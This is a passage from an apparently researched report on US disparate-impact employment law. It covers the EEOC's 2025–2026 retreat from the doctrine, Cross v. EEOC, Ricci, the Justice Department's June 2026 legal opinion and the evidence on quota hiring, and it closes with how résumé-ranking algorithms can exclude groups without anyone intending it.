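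The EEOC has also lost some of the staff it would need to resume disparate impact work. According to Seyfarth Shaw, the agency has eliminated the jobs of many in-house statisticians and labour economists. A later Commission could withdraw the memo in a day, but replacing those staff would take much longer.

### The 2026 plan and the arrest-record guidance

Once the Commission had a quorum again, it made the policy formal in its *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), signed on June 4. The plan replaced a Biden-era one and runs to fiscal 2029. The Commission acknowledges that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, but concludes that intentional discrimination is inherently more egregious. It promises to eliminate disparate impact from investigations "to the maximum degree possible" and says it will not start or continue any lawsuit based on the theory.

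The Commission gives two reasons. It has limited resources and receives more than 80,000 charges and 250,000 inquiries in an average year. It also regards itself as an executive branch agency that uses its discretion to advance the administration's policies. The law firm Ogletree Deakins calls this a practical departure from the EEOC's history of independence.

In the plan, the Commission says its listed priorities don't prevent it from pursuing other cases, but it makes no such allowance for disparate-impact lawsuits. The plan also covers more than the memo because it applies to every statute the EEOC enforces, including the disability statute. The Commission does not say whether it will still sue over tests that screen out disabled people, which Congress prohibited in separate language.

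Later in June the Commission rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, which had given employers that followed them a good-faith defence. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action* advises companies to review any practice that takes race or sex into account. An employer that finds a race or sex gap in its hiring is therefore under less pressure from the EEOC to correct it, and has more reason to be careful about the method it uses.

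On October 28, 2026, the Commission voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately. The guidance set out how the EEOC applied disparate-impact law to criminal-record checks like those Sheetz, BMW and Dollar General used. It advised employers to consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involved, and to give the applicant a chance to explain. In its announcement, the EEOC said that employers don't have to abandon lawful practices they adopted because of the guidance, and that the policies the guidance replaced in 2012 don't come back into force.

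In 2019, in a suit brought by Texas, the Fifth Circuit held that the guidance amounted to a binding rule, which the EEOC had no authority to issue, and barred the agency from enforcing it against the state. Withdrawing the guidance doesn't change what a rejected applicant must prove in court, but employers lose the most detailed federal advice on how to design a lawful check. The EEOC had already removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website.

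### Other agencies

In February 2025, before the order, the Justice Department dropped disparate-impact cases over police or fire department tests in South Bend, Indiana; Durham, North Carolina; Cobb County, Georgia; and Maryland. Because the EEOC can't sue state and local employers under Title VII, no other federal agency could continue those cases.

In December 2025 the department went further and removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. According to Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update* (2026), the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights followed with its own repeal, arguing that the repeal aligned its rules with the statute.

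These repeals changed the law more than anything the EEOC has done. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the text of Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that private individuals can't sue to enforce regulations that go further. Disparate impact liability under Title VI therefore came only from agency regulations, which only the government could enforce, so an agency can end that liability by repealing its regulation. Title VII's text includes disparate impact and allows private suits, so the liability remains even if the EEOC stops enforcing it.

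The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026. It had used the theory in 2022 against Passport, a group of car dealerships whose Black and Latino customers paid more on average. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the commission now argues such cases exceed its authority and effectively force companies to make decisions based on race. The change affects scoring software outside employment, such as programs that set prices or approve customers, because the FTC was one of the few federal agencies able to act there.

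### Heckler v. Chaney

Federal agencies have wide discretion not to enforce the law. The leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which prisoners sentenced to die by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for a purpose the agency had not approved. The agency declined, and the prisoners sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions.

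The Supreme Court ruled for the agency. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that an agency deciding whether to act has to weigh its staff, its chances of success and its other priorities, and that judges are poorly placed to weigh these for it. He added that an agency that does nothing isn't using its power to coerce anyone. He compared an agency's decision not to act to a prosecutor's choice not to charge a suspect, and held that courts should presume they can't review the agency's decision.

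Congress can overcome that presumption by telling an agency when it must act. The Court distinguished *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), a case about union elections, because the statute there said the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a complaint and "shall" sue if he found probable cause. In a footnote, the Court also left open what should happen if an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abdicating its statutory responsibilities.

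Title VII falls between the two cases. The Commission "may" sue when conciliation fails, so *Chaney* strongly protects its decision to bring no disparate-impact suits. But when a worker files a charge, the Commission "shall make an investigation thereof", and the statute makes no exception for charges about disparate impact. In *Martini v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (1999), the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court for Washington, held that the EEOC could not let workers sue before 180 days had passed, because doing so undermined its duty to investigate every charge.

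### Cross v. EEOC

Leah Cross delivered packages for Amazon in 2022, and the company fired her for missing its delivery quotas. In May 2023 she filed a charge alleging that the quotas left drivers no time to use a bathroom, and that this had a disparate impact on women. The EEOC interviewed her in January 2025, then closed her charge on September 29, 2025, two weeks after the memo.

Cross sued the EEOC in Washington three weeks later. Her lawyers included Karla Gilbride, the agency's former general counsel. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cross v. U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*, she claimed under the Administrative Procedure Act that the memo contradicted the EEOC's duties under Title VII and the age statute, that the agency had arbitrarily reversed a long-standing policy, that it had exceeded its authority, and that it had skipped the required procedure,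 in part by making a rule without a quorum.

She asked Judge Trevor McFadden to suspend the memo during the case, extend the deadlines for other workers whose charges the EEOC had closed, and make the agency notify them. The EEOC replied that she had no standing, that the memo was not the kind of final decision a court can review, and that enforcement was at its discretion. It also pointed out that she could still sue Amazon.

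The main question at the November 12 hearing was whether an investigation is like a prosecution. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Mulls Amazon Driver Ability to Sue Over Dropped EEOC Probe* (2025) reports that Gilbride argued Title VII lets the EEOC choose how to investigate and whether to sue, but not whether to investigate at all. She added that Cross had lost information that would have helped her in a suit of her own. Abhishek Kambli, for the Justice Department, answered that investigations and prosecutions were "peas in a pod".

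McFadden dismissed the case on November 25. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would remedy. He held that closing Cross's investigation was not an injury courts recognise, and that she had not shown a ruling in her favour would remedy it anyway. An order to reopen the investigation would not have required the EEOC to find cause or Amazon to settle.

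He relied on *United States v. Texas* (2023), in which two states tried to make the government arrest more immigrants. The Supreme Court held that the states lacked standing, because courts don't normally hear demands for more arrests or prosecutions. The immigration statutes also used the word "shall", and the Court observed that officials usually keep their discretion even under commands that look mandatory. That is the best answer to Gilbride's textual argument, but it's incomplete, because *Texas* concerned an arrest policy, not a complaint from someone entitled by statute to an investigation.

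Because McFadden found that Cross lacked standing, he did not decide any of the four claims. No court has ruled on whether "shall" requires the EEOC to investigate disparate-impact charges, or whether the agency needed a quorum or public comments before it adopted the memo. The 2026 plan weakens the quorum objection for the future, since the Commission approved it with a quorum. Cross had until late January 2026 to appeal, and the docket the Clearinghouse published in July showed no appeal.

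A second court has since followed McFadden. FreeState Justice, a legal charity in Baltimore, sued the EEOC for restricting its work on gender identity charges, arguing that the agency was throwing out a whole category of them. In a *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Chief Judge George Russell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland called the agency's decision "deeply troubling" but adopted the reasoning in *Cross* and dismissed the case. He quoted McFadden's remark that enforcement discretion applies "across the board", including when judges disagree with an agency's choices.

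Russell also listed the situations in which the Supreme Court thought the analysis might differ. One is when the executive branch has "wholly abandoned" its statutory responsibilities to make arrests or bring prosecutions. He wrote that none was present, without explaining why. A future plaintiff has the most room to argue about abandonment, although the EEOC could reply that it still handles tens of thousands of other charges a year.

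### Setting priorities or refusing to carry out a statute

The first argument for the EEOC is that an agency with 159 field lawyers and more than 91,000 new charges a year can't investigate them all fully, and no court has required it to. Since 1995 it has sorted incoming charges by apparent merit and closed the weakest after little investigation. A newly elected administration may also reasonably think that deliberate discrimination deserves the staff's time first. Workers keep their right to sue, so closing their charges is less serious than refusing to enforce a law that nobody else can enforce. Duane Morris' *The EEOC Can Chart Its Own Path* (2025) reads *Cross* as confirming that courts will not interfere with these choices.

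Critics reply that the agency is not ranking charges, because the memo required staff to close even strong ones based on the legal theory behind them, whereas an investigator who closes a weak charge is judging that particular charge. Public Citizen's *Cross v. EEOC*, a page by one of the groups that represented Cross, stresses that Congress required the agency to investigate all charges of workplace discrimination. Congress also defined disparate impact as discrimination in 1991, so on this view the EEOC may not treat the doctrine as outside the statute, even if it dislikes it.

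The agency's conduct in the Sheetz case partly supports the critics. Scarce resources can justify not starting a case, but they are a weak reason to drop one after an investigation that, according to Miller's lawyer, lasted nearly a decade. The agency's motion cited only the executive order, not a lack of resources. But Title VII let the agency choose whether to sue, and nothing in the statute forbids a president's appointees from following his priorities when they make that choice.

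A blanket rule against filing disparate-impact suits is therefore probably lawful. Closing charges without investigating them is much harder to reconcile with the word "shall", and *Martini* suggests that at least one appeals court would have read the word as Cross did. But if nobody has standing to challenge the closures, they can continue, even if unlawful, until the Commission or Congress ends them.

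The question could still reach a court through an employer. Suppose the parcel company is in Washington, D.C., and the EEOC closes the applicant's charge ten days after she files. When she sues, the company could cite *Martini* and argue that her suit is premature because the agency never investigated. She has standing to sue the company, so the judge would have to decide whether the EEOC's closure was valid. If the company won, the judge might send her back to an agency that has already refused to investigate. Some other appeals courts, including the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, accept early right-to-sue notices, so an applicant there would not face this obstacle.

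## Does disparate-impact liability push employers towards unconstitutional race-conscious decisions?

In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered in June that they are not. Its main objection is that employers who fear a lawsuit over unequal results can reduce the risk by making the results equal, and the quickest way to do that is to hire by race. Because the Constitution forbids the federal government to discriminate by race, the office concludes that the government may not pressure employers into doing it either.

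The argument that disparate-impact liability pushes employers towards unconstitutional race-conscious decisions combines a legal claim, that an employer discriminates when it changes a test because of the test's racial results, with a factual claim, that employers respond to the threat of liability with quotas. The legal claim has gained ground as the Supreme Court has become more hostile to any use of race, but there is little evidence of quotas.

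### Heriot's argument

Gail Heriot, a law professor who has served on the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, starts from the claim that every job qualification has a disparate impact on some protected group. As examples, she and Peter Kirsanow told the Supreme Court in *Brief Amici Curiae of Gail Heriot and Peter Kirsanow* that men are stronger on average than women, Unitarians are more likely than Baptists to have college degrees, and Cambodian Americans are more likely than other people to have worked in a doughnut shop. Heriot has promised $10,000 to anyone who finds a job requirement that all the groups protected by Title VII meet equally often. Nobody has claimed it, according to Alison Somin's *Disparate Impact As a Non-Delegation Violation and Major Question* (2024).

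If that is right, almost every hiring rule is unlawful until the employer justifies it, as Heriot (2020) argues in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*. Justifying a rule can be expensive, and few employers hire enough people for a statistically sound validation study. The EEOC can't sue every employer, so it chooses which ones to pursue. Heriot and Kirsanow call this an opportunity for political favouritism. They think sensible employers respond by staying on good terms with the agency and keeping their criteria vague.

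Alison Somin gives examples of this favouritism. In 2012 the EEOC strongly discouraged criminal record checks, and it investigated the security company G4S over them, although there is an obvious reason to check the records of armed guards. But the agency opened no disparate-impact investigation when employers required COVID-19 vaccination, although Black workers were less likely to be vaccinated. She attributes the difference to the politics of the agency's staff and its Democratic majority. The agency may also have thought that employers could easily justify a vaccine rule during a pandemic, so the contrast is weaker evidence of bias than she suggests.

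She argues that Congress gave agencies so much discretion that it unconstitutionally delegated its lawmaking power. She says this objection doesn't apply to lawsuits by private workers, so it covers little now that the EEOC has stopped bringing these cases.

Defenders often answer that the four-fifths rule limits the doctrine, but Heriot and Kirsanow call the rule "cold comfort" because some group will usually fall below the line when an employer compares several ethnic groups. Arithmetic supports them. Suppose five groups of 40 applicants take a test that every applicant has a 50 percent chance of passing. Luck alone would typically give the lowest group a pass rate of about 41 percent and the highest about 59 percent, a ratio of 0.69, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

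Courts would dismiss most gaps of that kind as chance, which weakens the claim that everything is presumptively illegal. A plaintiff has to show a statistically significant gap among real applicants and trace it to a particular practice. A doughnut shop that hires six people a year will probably never produce such a gap, and if it did, it could easily defend a preference for people who have made doughnuts. How far Heriot is right therefore depends on how hard it is to prove business necessity. Scholars have proposed standards ranging from a practice "related to" the job to one crucial to the company's survival. Alison Somin says many employers act as if the defence gave them no real protection, but she offers no data on how many.

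### Ricci v. DeStefano

The critics' main example is New Haven, Connecticut. In 2003 its fire department gave written and oral exams to 118 firefighters who wanted to become lieutenants or captains. The city had 15 vacancies, and no Black candidate scored high enough to fill one. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, others if it didn't, and the city threw the results out. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued for intentional discrimination.

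The Supreme Court ruled for them in 2009 by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that rejecting the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment. To reconcile Title VII's two prohibitions, he held that an employer may take race-conscious action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A large gap in pass rates is not enough, since the test may still be job related. New Haven's exams were job related, and the city had no strong evidence that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap. According to the Washington Examiner's *Justice Department sets stage for end of racial hiring quotas*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that the city would have lost a disparate-impact suit.

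Kennedy also allowed employers to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. The parcel company could therefore try out several lifting tests, see how men and women do on each, and choose one before anyone applies. If it instead gave applicants the crate test, saw that 80 men and 30 women had passed, and cancelled the results to hire more women, the successful men could sue under the same reasoning. The company would then need strong evidence that the crate test was unlawful.

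Justice Antonin Scalia joined Kennedy's opinion but also wrote a solo concurrence. He thought the Court had postponed "the evil day" when it would have to decide whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional. Kennedy's rule covers employers that act when the law doesn't require it, but Scalia pointed to employers that would be liable, which Title VII requires to change their practices because of the racial results. He argued that the disparate-impact provisions place "a racial thumb on the scales", and that if the government may not discriminate by race, it may not order employers to do so.

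Scalia's reasoning depends on treating a change of test as a racial decision. Dropping a test unrelated to the job changes the rules for every candidate, whereas adding points to Black candidates' scores treats individuals differently by race, which the 1991 Act forbids. If the parcel company switched to a lighter crate, some of the 20 men who failed the heavy one would also get jobs. Scalia would answer that the company still acted because of the group results, and that the men who lost their advantage lost it for that reason. The Supreme Court has never chosen between these two descriptions in a Title VII case.

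The Office of Legal Counsel cites New Haven as proof that disparate-impact liability pushes employers towards race-conscious decisions, because the city discarded its exam results even though it was not liable. This is a fair point about how an employer that fears being sued behaves, but the city lost the case, and an employer that does the same today knows it may have to pay. Keeping the results did not fully protect New Haven either. Kennedy had written that his ruling should shield the city from a disparate-impact suit over the exams, but in 2011 the Second Circuit let a Black firefighter bring one over how much the written part counted.

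### Inclusive Communities and Callais

Heriot and Kirsanow wrote their brief for a housing case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas non-profit accused a Texas agency of approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Kennedy, again writing for the majority, warned that if courts imposed liability for a statistical disparity alone, developers and officials might adopt quotas, which could raise constitutional problems.

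He described safeguards against this. Defendants must have leeway to explain the valid interest behind a policy. Plaintiffs must meet a "robust causality requirement", so that no one is liable for a disparity they didn't create. Courts should use the doctrine to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", and their orders should avoid racial targets. Applying these safeguards in 2016, the trial judge ruled against the non-profit because it had not shown that the agency's policy caused the pattern.

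Both sides rely on this decision. Defenders of disparate-impact liability point out that the majority knew about the constitutional problem and still upheld disparate-impact claims. Kennedy wrote that such liability "has always been properly limited", which suggests that the ordinary doctrine already contained the safeguards. The Office of Legal Counsel instead writes that liability "must be" limited, and treats the safeguards as constitutional minimums that the EEOC's interpretation fails to meet. Kennedy's wording supports the defenders' reading better. But he also treated the business necessity defence as constitutionally important, so a court that made the defence nearly impossible to prove would probably be ignoring his warning.

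*Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) gave the critics a stronger precedent. It concerned section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had amended to cover election rules with discriminatory results and which courts had applied for decades without requiring proof of intent. The Supreme Court limited liability to circumstances that give rise to "a strong inference" of intentional discrimination. It also required plaintiffs to offer an alternative map that serves all the state's legitimate aims just as well. Three justices dissented, including Elena Kagan, who compared the new burden to a requirement to prove racial motive.

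Title VII closely parallels section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. Congress wrote both statutes in terms of results, and the Court saw a conflict between each and its view that government must ignore race. But a state that loses a section 2 case typically has to draw a district with race in mind, while an employer that loses a disparate-impact case can adopt a better test and hire whoever passes it. The National Women's Law Center (2026), in its reply to the Office of Legal Counsel, considers *Callais* irrelevant because it was about voting and the Fifteenth Amendment, but a majority willing to read an element close to intent into one results-based statute could do the same to another.

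### The opinion of June 9, 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel proposed a narrower reading of Title VII's disparate-impact provisions rather than asking for them to be struck down. It relied on constitutional avoidance, the principle that a court that can fairly read a statute in two ways should prefer the reading that raises no serious constitutional doubt. Under the office's reading, disparate impact would be a way of detecting hidden intent, and unequal results would matter only when they pointed to a significant likelihood that the employer had discriminated on purpose.

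The office reaches that result by setting three limits, which it calls "essential prerequisites to any imposition of liability". They would change each step of the ordinary test.

To prove business necessity, an employer would need to show only that its practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. The office presumes that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school diploma requirements are job related, and would find liability only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. To support this reading, it cites *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court said that "necessary" often means no more than convenient or useful.

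A plaintiff would have to identify the particular practice and show that it, rather than some outside factor, caused the gap. She would have to allege facts supporting this in her first court filing, before she can demand the employer's records. Much of this is already law, because Congress kept the specific-practice requirement in 1991.

The plaintiff would also have to propose another practice that reduces the disparity and serves the employer just as well, taking cost and other burdens into account. If the cost or effectiveness of her proposal were reasonably debatable, she would lose.

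The parcel company would win under these limits. It could say that stronger loaders are useful, and the woman who failed the crate test would have to prove that a lighter crate picks loaders equally well. Duke Power might have won too, since its diploma rule is now on the list of requirements presumed to be job-related. The office argues that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and began using its tests on the day Title VII took effect. That is plausible, but the Supreme Court accepted a finding that Duke Power had no discriminatory motive and still ruled against it.

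The office's attack on the Uniform Guidelines follows from its view of business necessity. If an employer has to show only that a test is reasonable, demanding a technical study makes no sense. The office adds that the Guidelines make employers find out which part of a hiring process causes a gap, although Title VII gives that task to the plaintiff. It also objects that an employer can't know whether it must validate a test until it has counted the results by race, which brings race into nearly every hiring decision. Justice Harry Blackmun had already warned in *Albemarle* in 1975 that applying the EEOC's guidelines too rigidly would leave employers a choice between an impossibly expensive study and a subjective quota system.

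Courts have never treated the Guidelines as binding, and some accept other proof that a test works, which weakens the office's case against validation. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in the Justice Department's announcement (2026) that the opinion would allow businesses to hire based on performance, but employers whose tests predicted performance already had a defence.

The office set age claims aside because the Constitution doesn't treat age as a suspect classification, as it does race. It made no such exception for sex, though courts review sex classifications less strictly than racial ones. The constitutional objection is therefore weaker against a claim by the woman who failed the crate test than against a Black applicant's claim, but the office would impose the same limits on both claims.

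The office also disagrees with allies such as Heriot and Kirsanow, who argued that Congress meant the 1991 Act to benefit women, Black people and Hispanic people, which would make the Act itself a racial preference. The office answers that white and male workers can bring disparate-impact claims on the same terms as anyone else, citing the Supreme Court's ruling in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that Title VII gives majority and minority groups the same protection. But it thinks this equal access doesn't remove employers' incentive to use quotas.

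The opinion guides executive agencies but doesn't bind judges. The National Women's Law Center points out that a federal court in California had rejected another of the office's interpretations three months earlier, in a dispute over funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

### What the statute's text allows

Constitutional avoidance only works if the text can bear the preferred reading, and the office's reading is hard to reconcile with the Act. A presumption that tests are job related moves the burden of persuasion back towards the worker, which is close to the *Wards Cove* rule that Congress overruled. The Act also lets a plaintiff win if the employer fails to justify its practice, "or" if the plaintiff shows an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The office makes an alternative a condition of any liability, which replaces "or" with "and". It also adds the phrase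 "equally effective", which isn't in the statute, in square brackets when it quotes the provision.

Other parts of the 1991 Act are hard to explain if disparate impact was always about intent. The Act requires proof of intent to challenge a ban on hiring drug users, an exception that would add little if every disparate-impact claim already depended on suspected intent. The damages rule would make little sense either, because it distinguishes disparate impact from intentional discrimination. In *Ricci*, Scalia suggested that the disparate-impact provisions might survive as a tool for exposing intentional discrimination, and the office quotes him for that. But he added that they are arguably too broad for this reading, because they give no defence to an employer that acted in good faith.

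Former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on July 1, 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that the office relied on Scalia's solo opinion, ignored how the *Ricci* majority reconciled the two prohibitions, and identified no evidence that the doctrine pushes employers to hire by race. They worry that employers will use untested screening software if they no longer have to show that it measures anything the job requires.

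The officials also rely on the original 1964 text, which forbids practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. Heriot and Kirsanow quote the same provision but replace "or tend to deprive" with an ellipsis. Their better evidence is what the bill's sponsors said. While Congress was debating Title VII, an Illinois official ruled that Motorola could not use an intelligence test on which Black applicants did badly, and supporters quickly promised that the federal law would not ban such tests. Senators Clifford Case and Joseph Clark, who managed the bill, wrote that an employer could set its qualifications as high as it liked. This history makes it doubtful that Congress meant to enact the rule in *Griggs* in 1964, but it has no bearing on what Congress voted for in 1991.

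Some critics deny that the 1991 vote settles whether the law allows disparate-impact liability. Morenoff (2026) praises the office's constitutional analysis but argues that the original text can't support any such liability, even in its reduced form. A paper published by the Federalist Society likewise rejects the common view that Congress ratified *Griggs* in 1991. The office accepts that Congress acquiesced in the doctrine, which would be difficult to deny because the statute sets out how to prove an "unlawful employment practice based on disparate impact".

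Primus (2003), in *Equal Protection and Disparate Impact*, examined the constitutional problem before *Ricci*. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976) the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't prohibit unintended disparities, and remarked that legislatures may prohibit them. Lawyers took the remark as settled law, but it was not part of the holding. In later decisions the Court became suspicious of any law that allocates opportunities among racial groups, and Primus thought disparate-impact law was open to the same suspicion.

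Primus concluded that Title VII's standards "are not now unconstitutional" and that courts were unlikely to strike them down. He described several possible readings of the doctrine, including one that treats it as an evidentiary device for catching hidden discrimination and another that treats it as a way to address the lasting effects of past discrimination. The evidentiary reading raises few constitutional problems, since nobody doubts that Congress may ban intentional discrimination. The office quotes his phrase for this reading and treats it as the proper understanding of the law. But Primus argued against adopting the evidentiary reading because it gives up the doctrine's aim of addressing inherited inequality.

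Scalia's prediction is more than twenty years old, and the Court has become more sceptical of race-conscious law since then. If the Court took his view and also found that the text can't be read the way the office reads it, it would have to strike down the provisions entirely as they apply to race. Some defenders of disparate impact may come to prefer a narrow version of the doctrine to that risk.

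### Do employers hire by quota?

The *Ohio Employer Law Blog* (2026) finds the critics' account of employers implausible, observing that the law asks an employer to explain a policy, and that one who responds by hiring according to race has created a different legal problem. Employers' incentives mostly support this view. An employer caught hiring by race risks a jury trial and damages that don't apply to disparate impact alone. Since *Teal*, a balanced workforce doesn't protect an employer from claims by people its test rejected. A quota is therefore an expensive and unreliable defence, though it may still tempt employers that think they won't be caught.

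Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman argued in *The Q-Word as Red Herring* (1996) that disparate-impact liability doesn't induce hiring quotas, because it covers firing as well as hiring. If the parcel company hired 20 women who couldn't do the work and later dismissed most of them, it would have a new disparity to defend, and fired workers are much more likely to sue than rejected applicants. The prospect of those suits discourages quota hiring and may make the company wary of hiring members of the protected group at all. Far more of the EEOC's recent cases concern dismissal than hiring, which fits their premise. But their argument is about incentives and doesn't measure what employers did.

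In *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008), the economists David Autor and David Scarborough measured hiring at a national retail chain whose 1,363 stores replaced informal screening by managers with a computerised test over the course of a year. Because the stores switched at different times, the economists could compare the people each store hired before and after the change while allowing for chain-wide trends. Minority applicants scored worse on the test, but it had no measurable effect on the share of minority workers the stores hired. Employees hired with the test stayed in their jobs at least 10 percent longer than those hired without it, and the improvement was about as large for minority workers as for others.

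Autor and Scarborough argue that managers had already been taking group averages into account when they judged applicants informally. The test gave them better information about each person without changing the mix of people they hired. Quotas are an unlikely explanation, because stores that lowered the bar to maintain minority hiring should have gained less from those workers. The study covers one company and one kind of test. The company was also subject to Title VII throughout, so the study can't show what it would have done without the threat of liability.

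At this chain, managers' unrecorded judgement had been producing the same outcome as the test, so a critic of tests would be wrong to conclude from the gap in scores that the test had made hiring less equal. An employer that drops a test for fear of a suit may therefore return to a method that is no fairer and much harder to challenge. This is a better-supported criticism of the doctrine than the claim about quotas.

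Heriot and Kirsanow also argue that employers who can't check criminal records may avoid whole groups they regard as risky. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested a similar idea in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after both places barred questions about criminal records from application forms. Among employers that had asked the question, white applicants received 7 percent more replies than similar Black applicants before the bans and 43 percent more afterwards. Those laws are different from disparate-impact liability, but these employers responded to them by discriminating more against Black applicants, the opposite of a quota in their favour.

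Evidence about the effect of the recent retreat is anecdotal so far. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), labour economists said that fewer new clients had asked in recent years for company-wide audits for disparities. One also reported more interest in whether practices disadvantage white men. If fear of liability had been sustaining widespread quotas, minority hiring should fall at the companies most exposed to liability as that fear recedes. Testing this would be harder without the annual reports on the racial makeup of their workforces that employers have filed with the EEOC.

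### The Montgomery County case

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, which concerns admission to four selective middle schools in Maryland. The district changed its admissions rules about a decade ago to take account of poverty in applicants' schools, and the share of Asian American students fell. A group of parents sued in 2020. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), the district now admits students by a lottery it calls colour-blind, and students from richer schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher test scores to enter it.

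The parents allege intentional discrimination under the Constitution. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case because Asian American students still won a larger share of places than their share of the applicants. The Supreme Court will consider whether parents who challenge a neutral policy as intentionally discriminatory must show that their group's share of places was smaller than its share of applicants. Ilya Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, considers the Fourth Circuit's approach badly wrong because it would let officials deliberately cut a group's numbers as long as its share of places didn't fall below its share of applicants. His wife, Alison Somin, helped represent parents who lost an earlier case on the same point in Virginia.

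A ruling for the parents could affect employers that change a test to reduce a disparity. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to the parcel company, and switching to a lighter crate cuts men's share of those who pass from 73 percent to 60 percent. Under the Fourth Circuit's approach, the men have suffered no group disadvantage, because they still make up a larger share of those who pass than of those who applied. If the Supreme Court rejects that comparison and lower courts apply its reasoning to Title VII, men who lost out could argue that the company made the change because of sex, regardless of the final numbers. The effect would be most direct on public employers such as police and fire departments, because the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection does not bind private employers. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* also describes possible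 consequences for employment law.

The Office of Legal Counsel already holds a more radical view, that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If the Supreme Court adopted that view, an employer that accepted a less discriminatory alternative, as the 1991 Act encourages, might be admitting to discrimination. The Court can decide the Maryland case without going that far, because the question it accepted concerns only what harm the parents must show. It also doesn't need to decide whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional, because the case involves no disparate-impact statute. If the parents win, they can continue their lawsuit, but they will still have to prove that the school board meant to reduce the number of Asian American students.

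## How do hiring algorithms produce disparate impact, and why is it hard to detect?

New Haven threw out its exam results because it had seen how candidates of each race had done. An employer that buys a hiring algorithm from a vendor often doesn't know how the software scores applicants or how each group fares.

Much of this software relies on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past examples and uses them to score new cases. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) gave the first full account of how such software can discriminate without anyone intending it and how Title VII would treat the result.

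### How a résumé ranker can exclude a group

Suppose the parcel company also hires dispatchers, who plan delivery routes, and receives 5,000 applications for 20 posts. A vendor trains a résumé ranker on the records of the company's past applicants. The ranker scores each new résumé, and the company's recruiters read only the 500 highest-scoring ones. The ranker may exclude women even though nobody at the company or the vendor wants to.

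One cause is the labels in the training records, which mark the past applicants the ranker should treat as good examples. If the label is "hired", it reflects the prejudices of whoever did the hiring. When a manager throws away women's applications, the records still mark those women as rejected after he retires, and a ranker trained on those records will give low scores to résumés like theirs. Amazon had this kind of trouble with an internal hiring tool that discriminated against female applicants, which became public in 2018.

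The records may also contain too few women. If 950 of the company's past dispatchers were men and 50 were women, the software has plenty of data on which men did well and very little on which women did. Forty of the men might have organised fixtures for a football club and turned out to be good dispatchers, so mentioning a football club raises an applicant's score. Two women might have done the same for a netball club, but two are too few to form a pattern, so mentioning a netball club adds nothing.

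Deleting names and sex from résumés doesn't solve the problem, because other details act as proxies for them, such as a women's college, a gap of several years, a sport, a postcode or the applicant's wording. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* describes written language as the richest clue to an applicant's gender in résumés without names. If the vendor removes one proxy, the others still carry the information, but removing them all discards facts that help predict good work. Barocas (2019) observed in the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that there is no obvious way to decide how strongly a relevant fact must correlate with a protected trait before it becomes worrying.

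The vendor also has to choose what the ranker predicts. No database records who is a good dispatcher, so the vendor must use something that is recorded, such as length of service, supervisor ratings or routing errors. If women leave sooner because the shifts clash with school hours, a ranker that predicts length of service will rank them lower, even if they make fewer errors than men. A ranker that predicts errors might favour them, but the company may never learn that the vendor chose one measure over another.

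Barocas and Selbst stress that this kind of discrimination is hard to trace to its source and to explain to a court. An employer that wants to discriminate could also choose the data or the target variable for that purpose and use the software to conceal its intent.

### Audits that swap the name on a résumé

Many newer tools use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can read a résumé and answer questions about it. These tools may not use the employer's own hiring records. If they don't, any bias comes from the training text or from the developer's later training of the model, and it can favor or disadvantage a given group.

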